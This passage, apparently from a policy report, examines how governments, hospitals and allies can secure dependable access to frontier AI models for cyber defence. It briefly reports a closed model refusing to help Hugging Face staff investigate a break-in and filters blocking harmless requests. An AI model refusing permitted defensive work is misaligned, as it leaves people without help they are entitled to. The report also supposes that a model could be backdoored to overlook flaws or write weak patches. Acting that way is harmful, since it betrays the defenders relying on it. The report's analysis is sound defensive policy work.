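| Public closed model, such as Claude Fable | Good at finding flaws in source code | Usage fees and checking the results | The developer | Blocks most exploit work and some harmless requests |
| Claude Security | Mythos 5 scans code and suggests patches | An Enterprise plan | Anthropic | Users cannot direct the model to do other work |
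| Vendor with restricted access | A stronger model, with specialists to run it | The vendor's fees and waiting time | The vendor, and usually the developer | Fewer, because the vendor has looser filters |
| Open-weight model run in-house | Close to public closed models at finding known flaws | Servers and people to run them | Nobody outside | Few or none |

Public closed models are the quickest to start using. Their filters matter little to a programmer who wants to find and fix a flaw in source code. Anthropic has allowed every user to do this since Fable 5.1. The filters cause more trouble during an attack. In July, a closed model refused to help Hugging Face's staff investigate a break-in.

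Organizations without access to a restricted model can get some of its benefit through Claude Security or a vendor. Claude Security suits a company that has programmers to review patches. A hospital without programmers would get more from a vendor whose staff also make the repairs, but it has to compete with the vendor's other customers for the staff's time.

Open-weight models have improved most. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 already matched Claude Fable 5 at finding known flaws, though not at exploiting them. Defenders usually need the ability to find flaws more, because someone with the source code can often repair a flaw without writing an exploit. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so outsiders with enough computing power can now download and run a model with roughly the capabilities that Anthropic restricted in June.

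Hardware is a serious obstacle. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so just loading it at one byte per parameter takes about 750 gigabytes of memory. A large bank can buy suitable servers, while a smaller organisation can rent them if it is willing to let the server owner handle its code.

Confidentiality posed little difficulty in the British hackathons because the teams scanned code the government had already published. It will be harder to protect in the next phase, which extends to private code. New Zealand's NCSC warns that an AI service may send source code and other sensitive information to its vendor. A tax authority could use a public model on its published code and an in-house model on its private code.

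Scanning source code also misses configuration mistakes in live systems. When the AI Security Institute tried several models on its own live systems, they found and exploited critical flaws unknown to its staff, including misconfigured access controls and ways for a user to gain extra permissions. The most capable models combined several flaws to reach data they had no permission to see. A public closed model may refuse this work, but an open-weight model probably won't. Both need containment, and New Zealand's NCSC recommends a separate test environment and an account with only the permissions the task requires.

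### What a government can do for many organisations at once

A national team can build a six-stage scanning system and run it for hundreds of bodies, including town councils that may have no programmers to build their own. Britain has begun to do this within central government. Its two pilots, called Project Dromos, covered 548 code repositories in 18 departments and made 1,352 findings, according to *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026). The government said departments had fixed all the critical flaws, and it found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the findings. It is spending another £24 million to extend the work, particularly to higher-risk systems.

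The total is weak evidence of how much safer the departments are, because the government has not published how many findings were serious. In late November, a cyberattack that may have involved AI affected Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and officials took systems offline as a precaution. The prime minister has ordered a review of the government's defences.

National agencies can also help organisations without seeing their code, by scanning the country's internet addresses for outdated gateways and exposed administrator pages and telling the owners. This needs no frontier model, and it reaches small organisations that have no inventory of their systems. However, the agency needs a current contact for each owner, and owners with no technical staff may not know how to respond.

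An agency that learns of a flaw before a patch exists can advise people to disconnect the affected product without explaining why, but if it sent thousands of such messages, attackers would soon learn where to look. Early warnings are safest when they go to a few critical operators, or when attackers are already using the flaw, so keeping it secret would not protect anyone.

Open-source maintainers need help fixing flaws more than they need warnings about them. At the start of November, 4,458 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them had no known patch. If each took two working days to check and repair, fixing them all would take about 8,900 working days, or a year's work for 40 engineers. At an assumed £100,000 per engineer, that would cost £4 million, a sixth of Britain's new spending on Dromos. The real cost would be higher, because newcomers need time to learn each program and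 maintainers still have to review their patches. Everyone who installs the patches would benefit, whatever their country, so several governments could reasonably share the cost.

Exercises prepare organisations to work together when prevention fails. If an attack disables one hospital's records, neighbouring hospitals have to take its patients, and somebody has to decide when to divert ambulances. A regional exercise can show that two hospitals plan to call the same emergency contractor. Governments also have to prepare for faster incidents. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced work on responding to incidents involving AI agents, because these incidents could spread faster and more widely than other emergencies. It is also looking at how organisations could report near misses, so that others can learn from attacks that almost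 succeeded.

### A regional hospital with three technicians

Suppose a regional hospital has three technicians, 900 office computers and a scheduling program that a former employee wrote. It has no access to a restricted model and no money for large servers.

In the first week, the technicians list every service reachable from the internet and find 40. They switch off 18 that nobody needs and put 16 behind the VPN. The other six stay reachable, including the patient portal, the mail server and the VPN gateway itself. The technicians also turn on automatic updates for the office computers and sign up for the national agency's alerts.

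Over the next month, they give passkeys to administrators and to the suppliers who log in to maintain equipment. They move the scanners to a separate network that can only exchange images with the archive. The company that made the laboratory system no longer exists, so they isolate the system and ask for money to replace it. The hospital hires a company to monitor its network at night and authorises that company to disconnect computers without waiting for a manager's approval.

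In the second month, a technician has a public model examine a copy of the scheduling program that contains no patient data. The model reports 60 possible flaws, and a second model dismisses 35 of them. The remaining 25 would take 50 working days at two days each, so the technician starts with the five that a stranger could reach through the patient portal and finishes them in two weeks. A contractor takes on the rest.

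In the third month, the hospital rehearses losing its patient records. Restoring them takes four days instead of the planned one. The wards start keeping a daily offline copy of medication lists, and the technicians change the order in which they restore systems.

These steps remove 34 of the hospital's 40 services from direct reach, but its risk falls by less than 85%, because the remaining six include the ones attackers want most. An unknown flaw in the VPN gateway could still let an attacker in. The night-time monitoring might catch the attacker before they reach the records, but a fast AI agent would leave little time for that.

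The scanners also remain a weakness. If their manufacturer takes 60 days to approve a patch and attackers can exploit the flaw after two days, each such flaw leaves the scanners vulnerable for 58 days. Because the scanners are on a separate network, an attacker has to break in elsewhere first, but a supplier's maintenance account could give them a way in.

Backups can't make stolen records private again. The hospital also sends patient data to an outside laboratory and staff data to a payroll company. It can restrict their accounts on its own network and ask how quickly they install patches, but it can't repair their systems.

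## How could countries secure dependable access?

A hospital can close network connections and practise recovery by itself, but it cannot decide whether its country will have access to a frontier model next year. Governments are trying to secure access by building models at home or with allies, bargaining with developers and the US government, using the law, and negotiating international rules. Access is dependable if a government knows what could end it, gets enough notice to prepare, and has an alternative.

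### Building models at home or with allies

On 14 June, two days after the US export directive took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters, "It is never a good idea to have one option." He blamed nobody for the shutdown but said countries would be at fault if they accepted it and did not "build out and diversify" (AP, 2026). He made the same argument about trade. Canada sends more than 70% of its exports to the United States, and Carney wants to double its exports to other countries within a decade.

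A second supplier reduces the risk of losing access, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each American developer has a 10% chance of cutting a government off in a given year, perhaps over a contract dispute, and there is a 5% chance that Washington stops all of them from supplying it. A government with one American supplier then has a 14.5% chance of losing access that year. With two, the chance of losing both is about 6%, and adding more American suppliers cannot bring it below 5%. If the government also keeps a non-American model, with its own 10% chance of failing, the chance of losing all access falls to about 0.6%.

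But the fallback has to be good enough to use. Europe's main candidate is Mistral, a French developer. In March Techzine found no benchmark on which Mistral matched Claude, Gemini or the latest GPT models, and saw no other mature provider in Europe. In late October Mistral published the weights of Large 4, which The Next Web reported has a trillion parameters. That makes it larger than China's GLM-5.3, but size is a poor guide to hacking ability. AISI's December comparison covered Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 but not Large 4, so Mistral's distance from the leaders on cyber tasks is unknown. To match OpenAI, Mistral would have to break into Zero Energy, which neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 managed.

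Mistral has partners who want a European alternative. The bank BNP Paribas is working with it on an answer to Mythos, and Mistral has formed a defence alliance with Helsing, a German military AI company. Cohere in Canada and Sakana AI in Japan also develop language models. Some other well-known developers outside the United States and China, such as Germany's Black Forest Labs and Britain's Synthesia, specialise in images or video, which is little help in reading source code.

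The computing power to train a competitive model is expensive but within reach of a rich country. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, counting only the parameters that the model uses for that token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and learns from 30 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training takes about 52 days. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $25 million.

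That pays for a single successful training run. The developer also has to pay for failed experiments, the long practice on simulated systems that makes a model good at finding flaws, staff, and the chips that run the finished model. It then has to repeat most of this, because the leaders release a stronger model every few months. If the next model needs ten times as much computing, training it on the same schedule would take 100,000 chips. The European Commission announced plans in 2025 for AI "gigafactories" of about that size.

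Most of those chips would come from American designers, and the US government controls their export, so a country with its own model would still depend on the United States for the next generation of hardware. But a national model is safer than a subscription, because no foreign official can switch off a finished model that runs on chips the country already owns.

A cheaper option is to start with another developer's open-weight model. A group of allied governments with a shared data centre could train one further for security work, as Z.ai did with GLM. They could use Large 4, or Amazon's Ergo if it proves good at such work. On present evidence, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest base for cyber tasks.

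Once a ministry has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it, so in that respect it is more dependable than anything Anthropic or OpenAI sells. The ministry still has to trust the developer. Someone could have trained the model to overlook certain flaws or to write slightly weak patches for certain customers, and nobody can yet inspect a model's weights well enough to rule this out. Running the model on a closed network would stop it from sending code abroad, but it could still give bad advice. The ministry would need its own specialists, or a second model from a different country, to check the model's work.

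Relying on open Chinese models also carries political risks. Moonshot or Z.ai could keep its next model closed, and the US government has considered trade restrictions on Chinese AI companies. Before NATO's July summit, a State Department spokesperson said that every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities", according to ChinaTechNews' *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026). A government that built its defences on Moonshot's Kimi might find it harder to persuade American officials to trust it. But the option of using Kimi also gives a government leverage in negotiations with the US.

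### Bargaining with the developers and Washington

Foreign governments have some influence. American developers want their business, and Anthropic had filed plans for a public listing days before the June directive, as DW noted. Investors would not welcome the loss of every customer outside the United States. More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter against the directive, arguing that it took the strongest tools away from defenders. Washington also wants its allies to buy American AI, which they will do only if they can trust it, as Matthew Ferren argued in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

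The G7 leaders discussed this at Évian on 17 June, while the models were offline. French President Emmanuel Macron led talks on supplying the most advanced models through "trusted partners" and planned to push for European access, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). The EU accepted that powerful models might need restrictions but argued that these should not discriminate against trusted partners, according to Euronews (2026).

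Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition. Amodei wanted it to arrange "structured access" to frontier models, chip trade that excludes China, and joint responses to cyberattacks and other dangers. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a forum for common testing standards. Carney agreed the United States could lead the coalition, according to ICTbusiness' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the lunch produced no binding commitments.

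A coalition of this kind would give its members a known way to get access to the models and a place to raise complaints. It would also leave the United States in charge, although Carney had warned three days earlier about depending on it. Whether members could rely on the arrangement would depend on details that nobody settled at Évian, especially whether the United States could suspend a member without the other members' agreement and how much notice it would have to give.

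Negotiating at NATO was no easier. Officials expected the July summit's closing statement to mention AI and cyber security only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, told Politico that allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they disagree, and predicted that they would talk informally instead. Countries whose ministers can get a meeting with the US Treasury secretary, as Japan's did in May, have an advantage in private talks.

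#### Contracts that promise continuity

A government can also try to write dependability into its contract. Anthropic's standard terms offer little protection, but a large public customer might negotiate something better. It could ask for:

- 90 days' notice before the developer ends access for commercial reasons
- continued use of the previous model if the newest one becomes unavailable
- time to retrieve its results, and help with moving to another supplier
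- a named official at the developer who has to explain any suspension

These terms would protect a tax authority if Anthropic changed its strategy or retired a model halfway through a project. They would not have helped much in June, because a contract cannot require an American company to break American law. Contracts commonly excuse a supplier in that position, and even a customer that won compensation would still be without the model.

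The promise of access to an older model is probably the most useful of the four. In June some Glasswing members could fall back on Mythos Preview. A later directive could cover every version, but a customer with rights to several models is more likely to keep access to at least one.

#### Why local servers leave the United States in control

Many governments want the model to run on their own territory. Techzine expected that European governments considering OpenAI's tools would need guarantees on data protection, servers in Europe and an exit strategy. Data protection guarantees and European servers are easier to get than an exit strategy.

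If Anthropic had run Mythos in a data centre near Paris for French officials alone, the June directive would still have stopped them from using it, because it covered all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic would also still have been an American company, with American managers whom the US government could prosecute.

Moving the model abroad could strengthen Washington's legal position. Lawyers doubted that remote use of a model counts as an export, but sending a copy of the weights to France is much more clearly one. Model weights are no longer on the published control list, so shipping them might not require a licence today, but the Commerce Department still has the general powers it used in June. American rules can also apply to American technology after it has left the country.

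Storing data in France does not guarantee secrecy either. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can require an American provider to hand over data that it controls, wherever it stores the data. A US court could therefore order the provider to disclose a list of security weaknesses in the French tax system, even if the list never left France. The risk would be smaller if a French company ran the servers and only the French state held the encryption keys.

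France would be technically independent of Anthropic only if it held a working copy of the model's weights that needed no key, update or connection from the company. It could then keep using the model during a dispute, whatever American law required. But Anthropic could no longer monitor the users, close the account or be sure that nobody had stolen the copy. Its access programme depends on all three, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has much reason to provide such a copy.

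Local hosting doesn't protect a government from the event that alarmed Carney, but it is still worth paying for. It makes European data rules easier to follow when investigators need to share logs containing personal information with the model, and it keeps the service running if an undersea cable fails.

### What EU law can demand

The EU is the only foreign power whose law obliges American developers to open their models to its officials. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" became enforceable on 2 August 2026. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so even the $25 million example above would qualify.

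Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, including by simulated attack, to assess and reduce its risks, to report serious incidents and to protect it against theft. The Commission's power to examine models comes from Articles 91 and 92, not from Article 55 as The Next Web reported. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents. Article 92 lets it demand access to the model itself, through the developer's servers or by other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to examine it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

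In May, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that once enforcement began, the Commission would use these powers to make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed", LaCasse reported. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September without any public sign that the Commission had issued a formal demand.

However, the Commission may use this access only to check whether a developer is obeying the Act or to investigate risks to the EU as a whole. An evaluator can therefore measure how far Mythos gets into a simulated hospital network. Having Mythos search the real software of 500 Portuguese hospitals would protect the hospitals but give the Commission little information about Anthropic's compliance. The Act does not give hospitals, banks or national cyber agencies a right to an account.

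Even a generous reading of the Act would not give defenders access they could rely on. Evaluations are temporary, but defenders such as hospitals need continuing access because they install new software every month. The AI Office also has a small staff and many models to supervise. The Commission's strongest remedy against a dangerous model is to make the developer restrict it or withdraw it from the European market, which would reduce European defenders' access.

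A developer can also avoid the Act by not selling in Europe. Lucilla Sioli, who heads the AI Office, told the European Parliament that to operate in the EU, Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction. It is much less clear what the Commission could require of Anthropic if the company offered a model only to American organisations, as it did at first with Mythos 5.1.

The EU could pass a stronger law, such as one requiring any company that sells a restricted cyber model to one European customer to offer it to all accredited defenders in the EU on published terms. That would have helped euro-area banks in the spring. But if the US government forbade the same sales, the developer would probably leave the European market rather than break either law. The United States already treats European technology rules as a trade dispute, and the Commission has agreed to cut back parts of the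 AI Act to help European companies compete.

Laws on suppliers carry less risk of such a conflict. From December 2027 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected devices to design them securely. Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover managed IT providers and data centres and require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A pump manufacturer that must deal with flaws in its products has a strong reason to seek access to a frontier model, or to hire a vendor that has it, though neither measure provides that access.

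### The Paris Call, the Manchester Compact and the UN proposal

Three proposals for international rules appeared in November. None would give a government the right to use a model.

Macron presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, as the first signatories. Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day, and two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government.

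The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) describes safe AI as "widely available to all" in its opening sentence, but none of its three commitments is about availability. Signatories will develop a common way to evaluate frontier models, publish findings that are not sensitive and share testing tools. They will hold developers responsible for safety, with outside evaluation "where appropriate". They will also share information about serious cyber incidents through rapid alert systems that build on existing arrangements.

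The first and third commitments could help countries that have no model of their own. A ministry in Freetown could read comparable test results and learn sooner what attackers might be able to do. The declaration offers less assurance of continued access, because developers promise to be able to shut down their models in an emergency but not to keep them running for anyone.

The declaration is also voluntary, and the government that cut off foreign users in June has not signed it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the signatories. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement, and it sets no common limits on risk. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept its principles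 before they can sell in a market. That would make the principles enforceable, but again by threatening to keep a model out of a market.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed his Manchester Compact on 30 November. He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on four guardrails. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them as human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. None of these is about access, and governments could cite the last one to justify restricting it.

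The G20's advantage over the Paris Call is that both the United States and China belong to it, though either could block an agreement or reduce it to generalities. Burnham's offer to share the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute with other countries may help sooner. Few governments can build their own test ranges, and consulting the institute would help officials in countries such as Estonia or Kenya decide which model to request. The offer does not include the models, which belong to the developers, and for part of the autumn the US government withheld new American models even from the institute.

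António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made the broadest proposal at a summit in Barbados on 23 November. He asked member states to negotiate an AI Risk Management Framework with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight, plus support so that every country can apply it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wants the framework within a year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

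His proposal is the only one of the three that includes a plan for poorer countries. Guterres has suggested a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, and participants in Barbados proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that run AI models, which governments, companies and charities would pay for together. Such a pool could run Kimi or GLM for a dozen countries that could not afford the hardware on their own. So far, no one has announced any money for the fund or the pools.

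The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, wanted small states to have more control as buyers. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), she said yes when asked whether a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the developer's models in an emergency. She thinks the power to stop a model should be a condition of the sale. Such a switch would protect Barbados from a model that misbehaves, but it would not prevent an American official from turning the model off when Barbados needs it.

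### Narrower changes that could come sooner

Some smaller reforms would address the access problem more directly than any of these declarations.

The White House could publish whether foreign governments and companies can qualify as trusted partners under its August framework, and what they must show. Developers could tell rejected applicants which requirement they failed and set a deadline for appeals. Without a stated reason, a bank might suspect a secret objection from Washington when the problem is its login system, which it could fix in a month.

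**Trusted-partner status for allies.** The June executive order leaves open who can be a trusted partner, so the administration could admit allied agencies, such as the national cyber agencies of NATO members and Japan, without a new law. They would then get a covered model at the same time as American partners. To make this access dependable, the Commerce Department could write an exception for those agencies into its export rules. An existing exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, lets exporters ship many controlled goods to several dozen friendly countries without individual licences. Washington could revoke the new exception, but it would have to change a published rule rather than send a private letter. Each added agency would give thieves another place to steal access, so the United States would reasonably ask these agencies for the same security it expects of its own.

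**Funded access for poorer countries.** A fund that paid only for model accounts would mostly leave poorer countries with lists of flaws they had no time to fix, because checking and repairs would cost far more than using the model. If 50 countries each ran an exercise the size of Britain's government hackathons, the usage would cost £650,000 and produce about 20,350 findings. If each finding took two working days to check and repair, the work would take about 40,700 days, or a year for 185 engineers. At £30,000 a year per engineer, that would cost about £5.6 million, nearly 90% of the total.

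**Prompt warnings.** Britain learned more than the EU about December's weaknesses in cryptography. A fairer system would notify the cyber agency of every state that a serious flaw affects, but telling more agencies makes a leak more likely. If each agency has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the risk of at least one leak is 5% with 5 agencies, 39% with 50 and 85% with 190. Developers and the US government could reduce the harm from a leak by sending most states only advice, such as which product to disconnect or which encryption to replace first, and giving the technical details to the few agencies that must help with the repair. The alert systems in the Paris Call would be well suited to sending these warnings, if the United States took part.

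### What suits a large ally, a small ally and a poor country

| Strategy | Large ally, such as Japan | Small ally, such as Estonia | Low-income country, such as Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building models | Affordable as a fallback, and cheaper with partners | Only as a member of a joint project | Out of reach, but it could run a downloaded model on shared hardware |
| Bargaining | The fastest route, though Washington can reverse it | Better through the EU or NATO than alone | Weak, unless a regional body or a funder negotiates for many countries |
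| Law | Useful if developers value its market | Through the EU, for testing only | Little influence over foreign developers |
| International rules | Common tests and alerts, but no right of use | The same, plus expertise it lacks | The most to gain, if money follows |

A large ally should probably bargain for access first, because bargaining is the only strategy that has secured a frontier model within weeks. Japan waited eight weeks for Mythos Preview, and no laboratory could have built an equivalent in that time. A large ally can also afford a fallback in case it loses access. It could keep an open-weight model running on its own hardware, train it further for security work, and have its defenders use it regularly so that they can switch within a day. Some of that money would be wasted if Washington never cut anyone off again.

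A small ally gets little from a national model that is always a generation behind. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued before the NATO summit that allies can have every capability their adversaries have if they move first. But Estonia can't use the strongest American models until the developer and Washington allow it. It has more influence as one of 27 EU members or 32 NATO allies than it does alone, and NATO's agreement with OpenAI has already brought cyber models to the alliance's core institutions. However, members of a joint arrangement may also have to wait together, as EU members did for Mythos.

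An account with Anthropic is seldom the first thing a low-income country should ask for. Sierra Leone has signed the Paris Call, but it has few specialists to act on a model's findings and no realistic prospect of training a competitor to Mythos. It would gain more from early warnings, repairs to the shared software its ministries use, and a regional team that could scan the ministries' own programs with an open-weight model and stay to fix them. Most of this needs no approval from Washington, but someone would have to pay the engineers.
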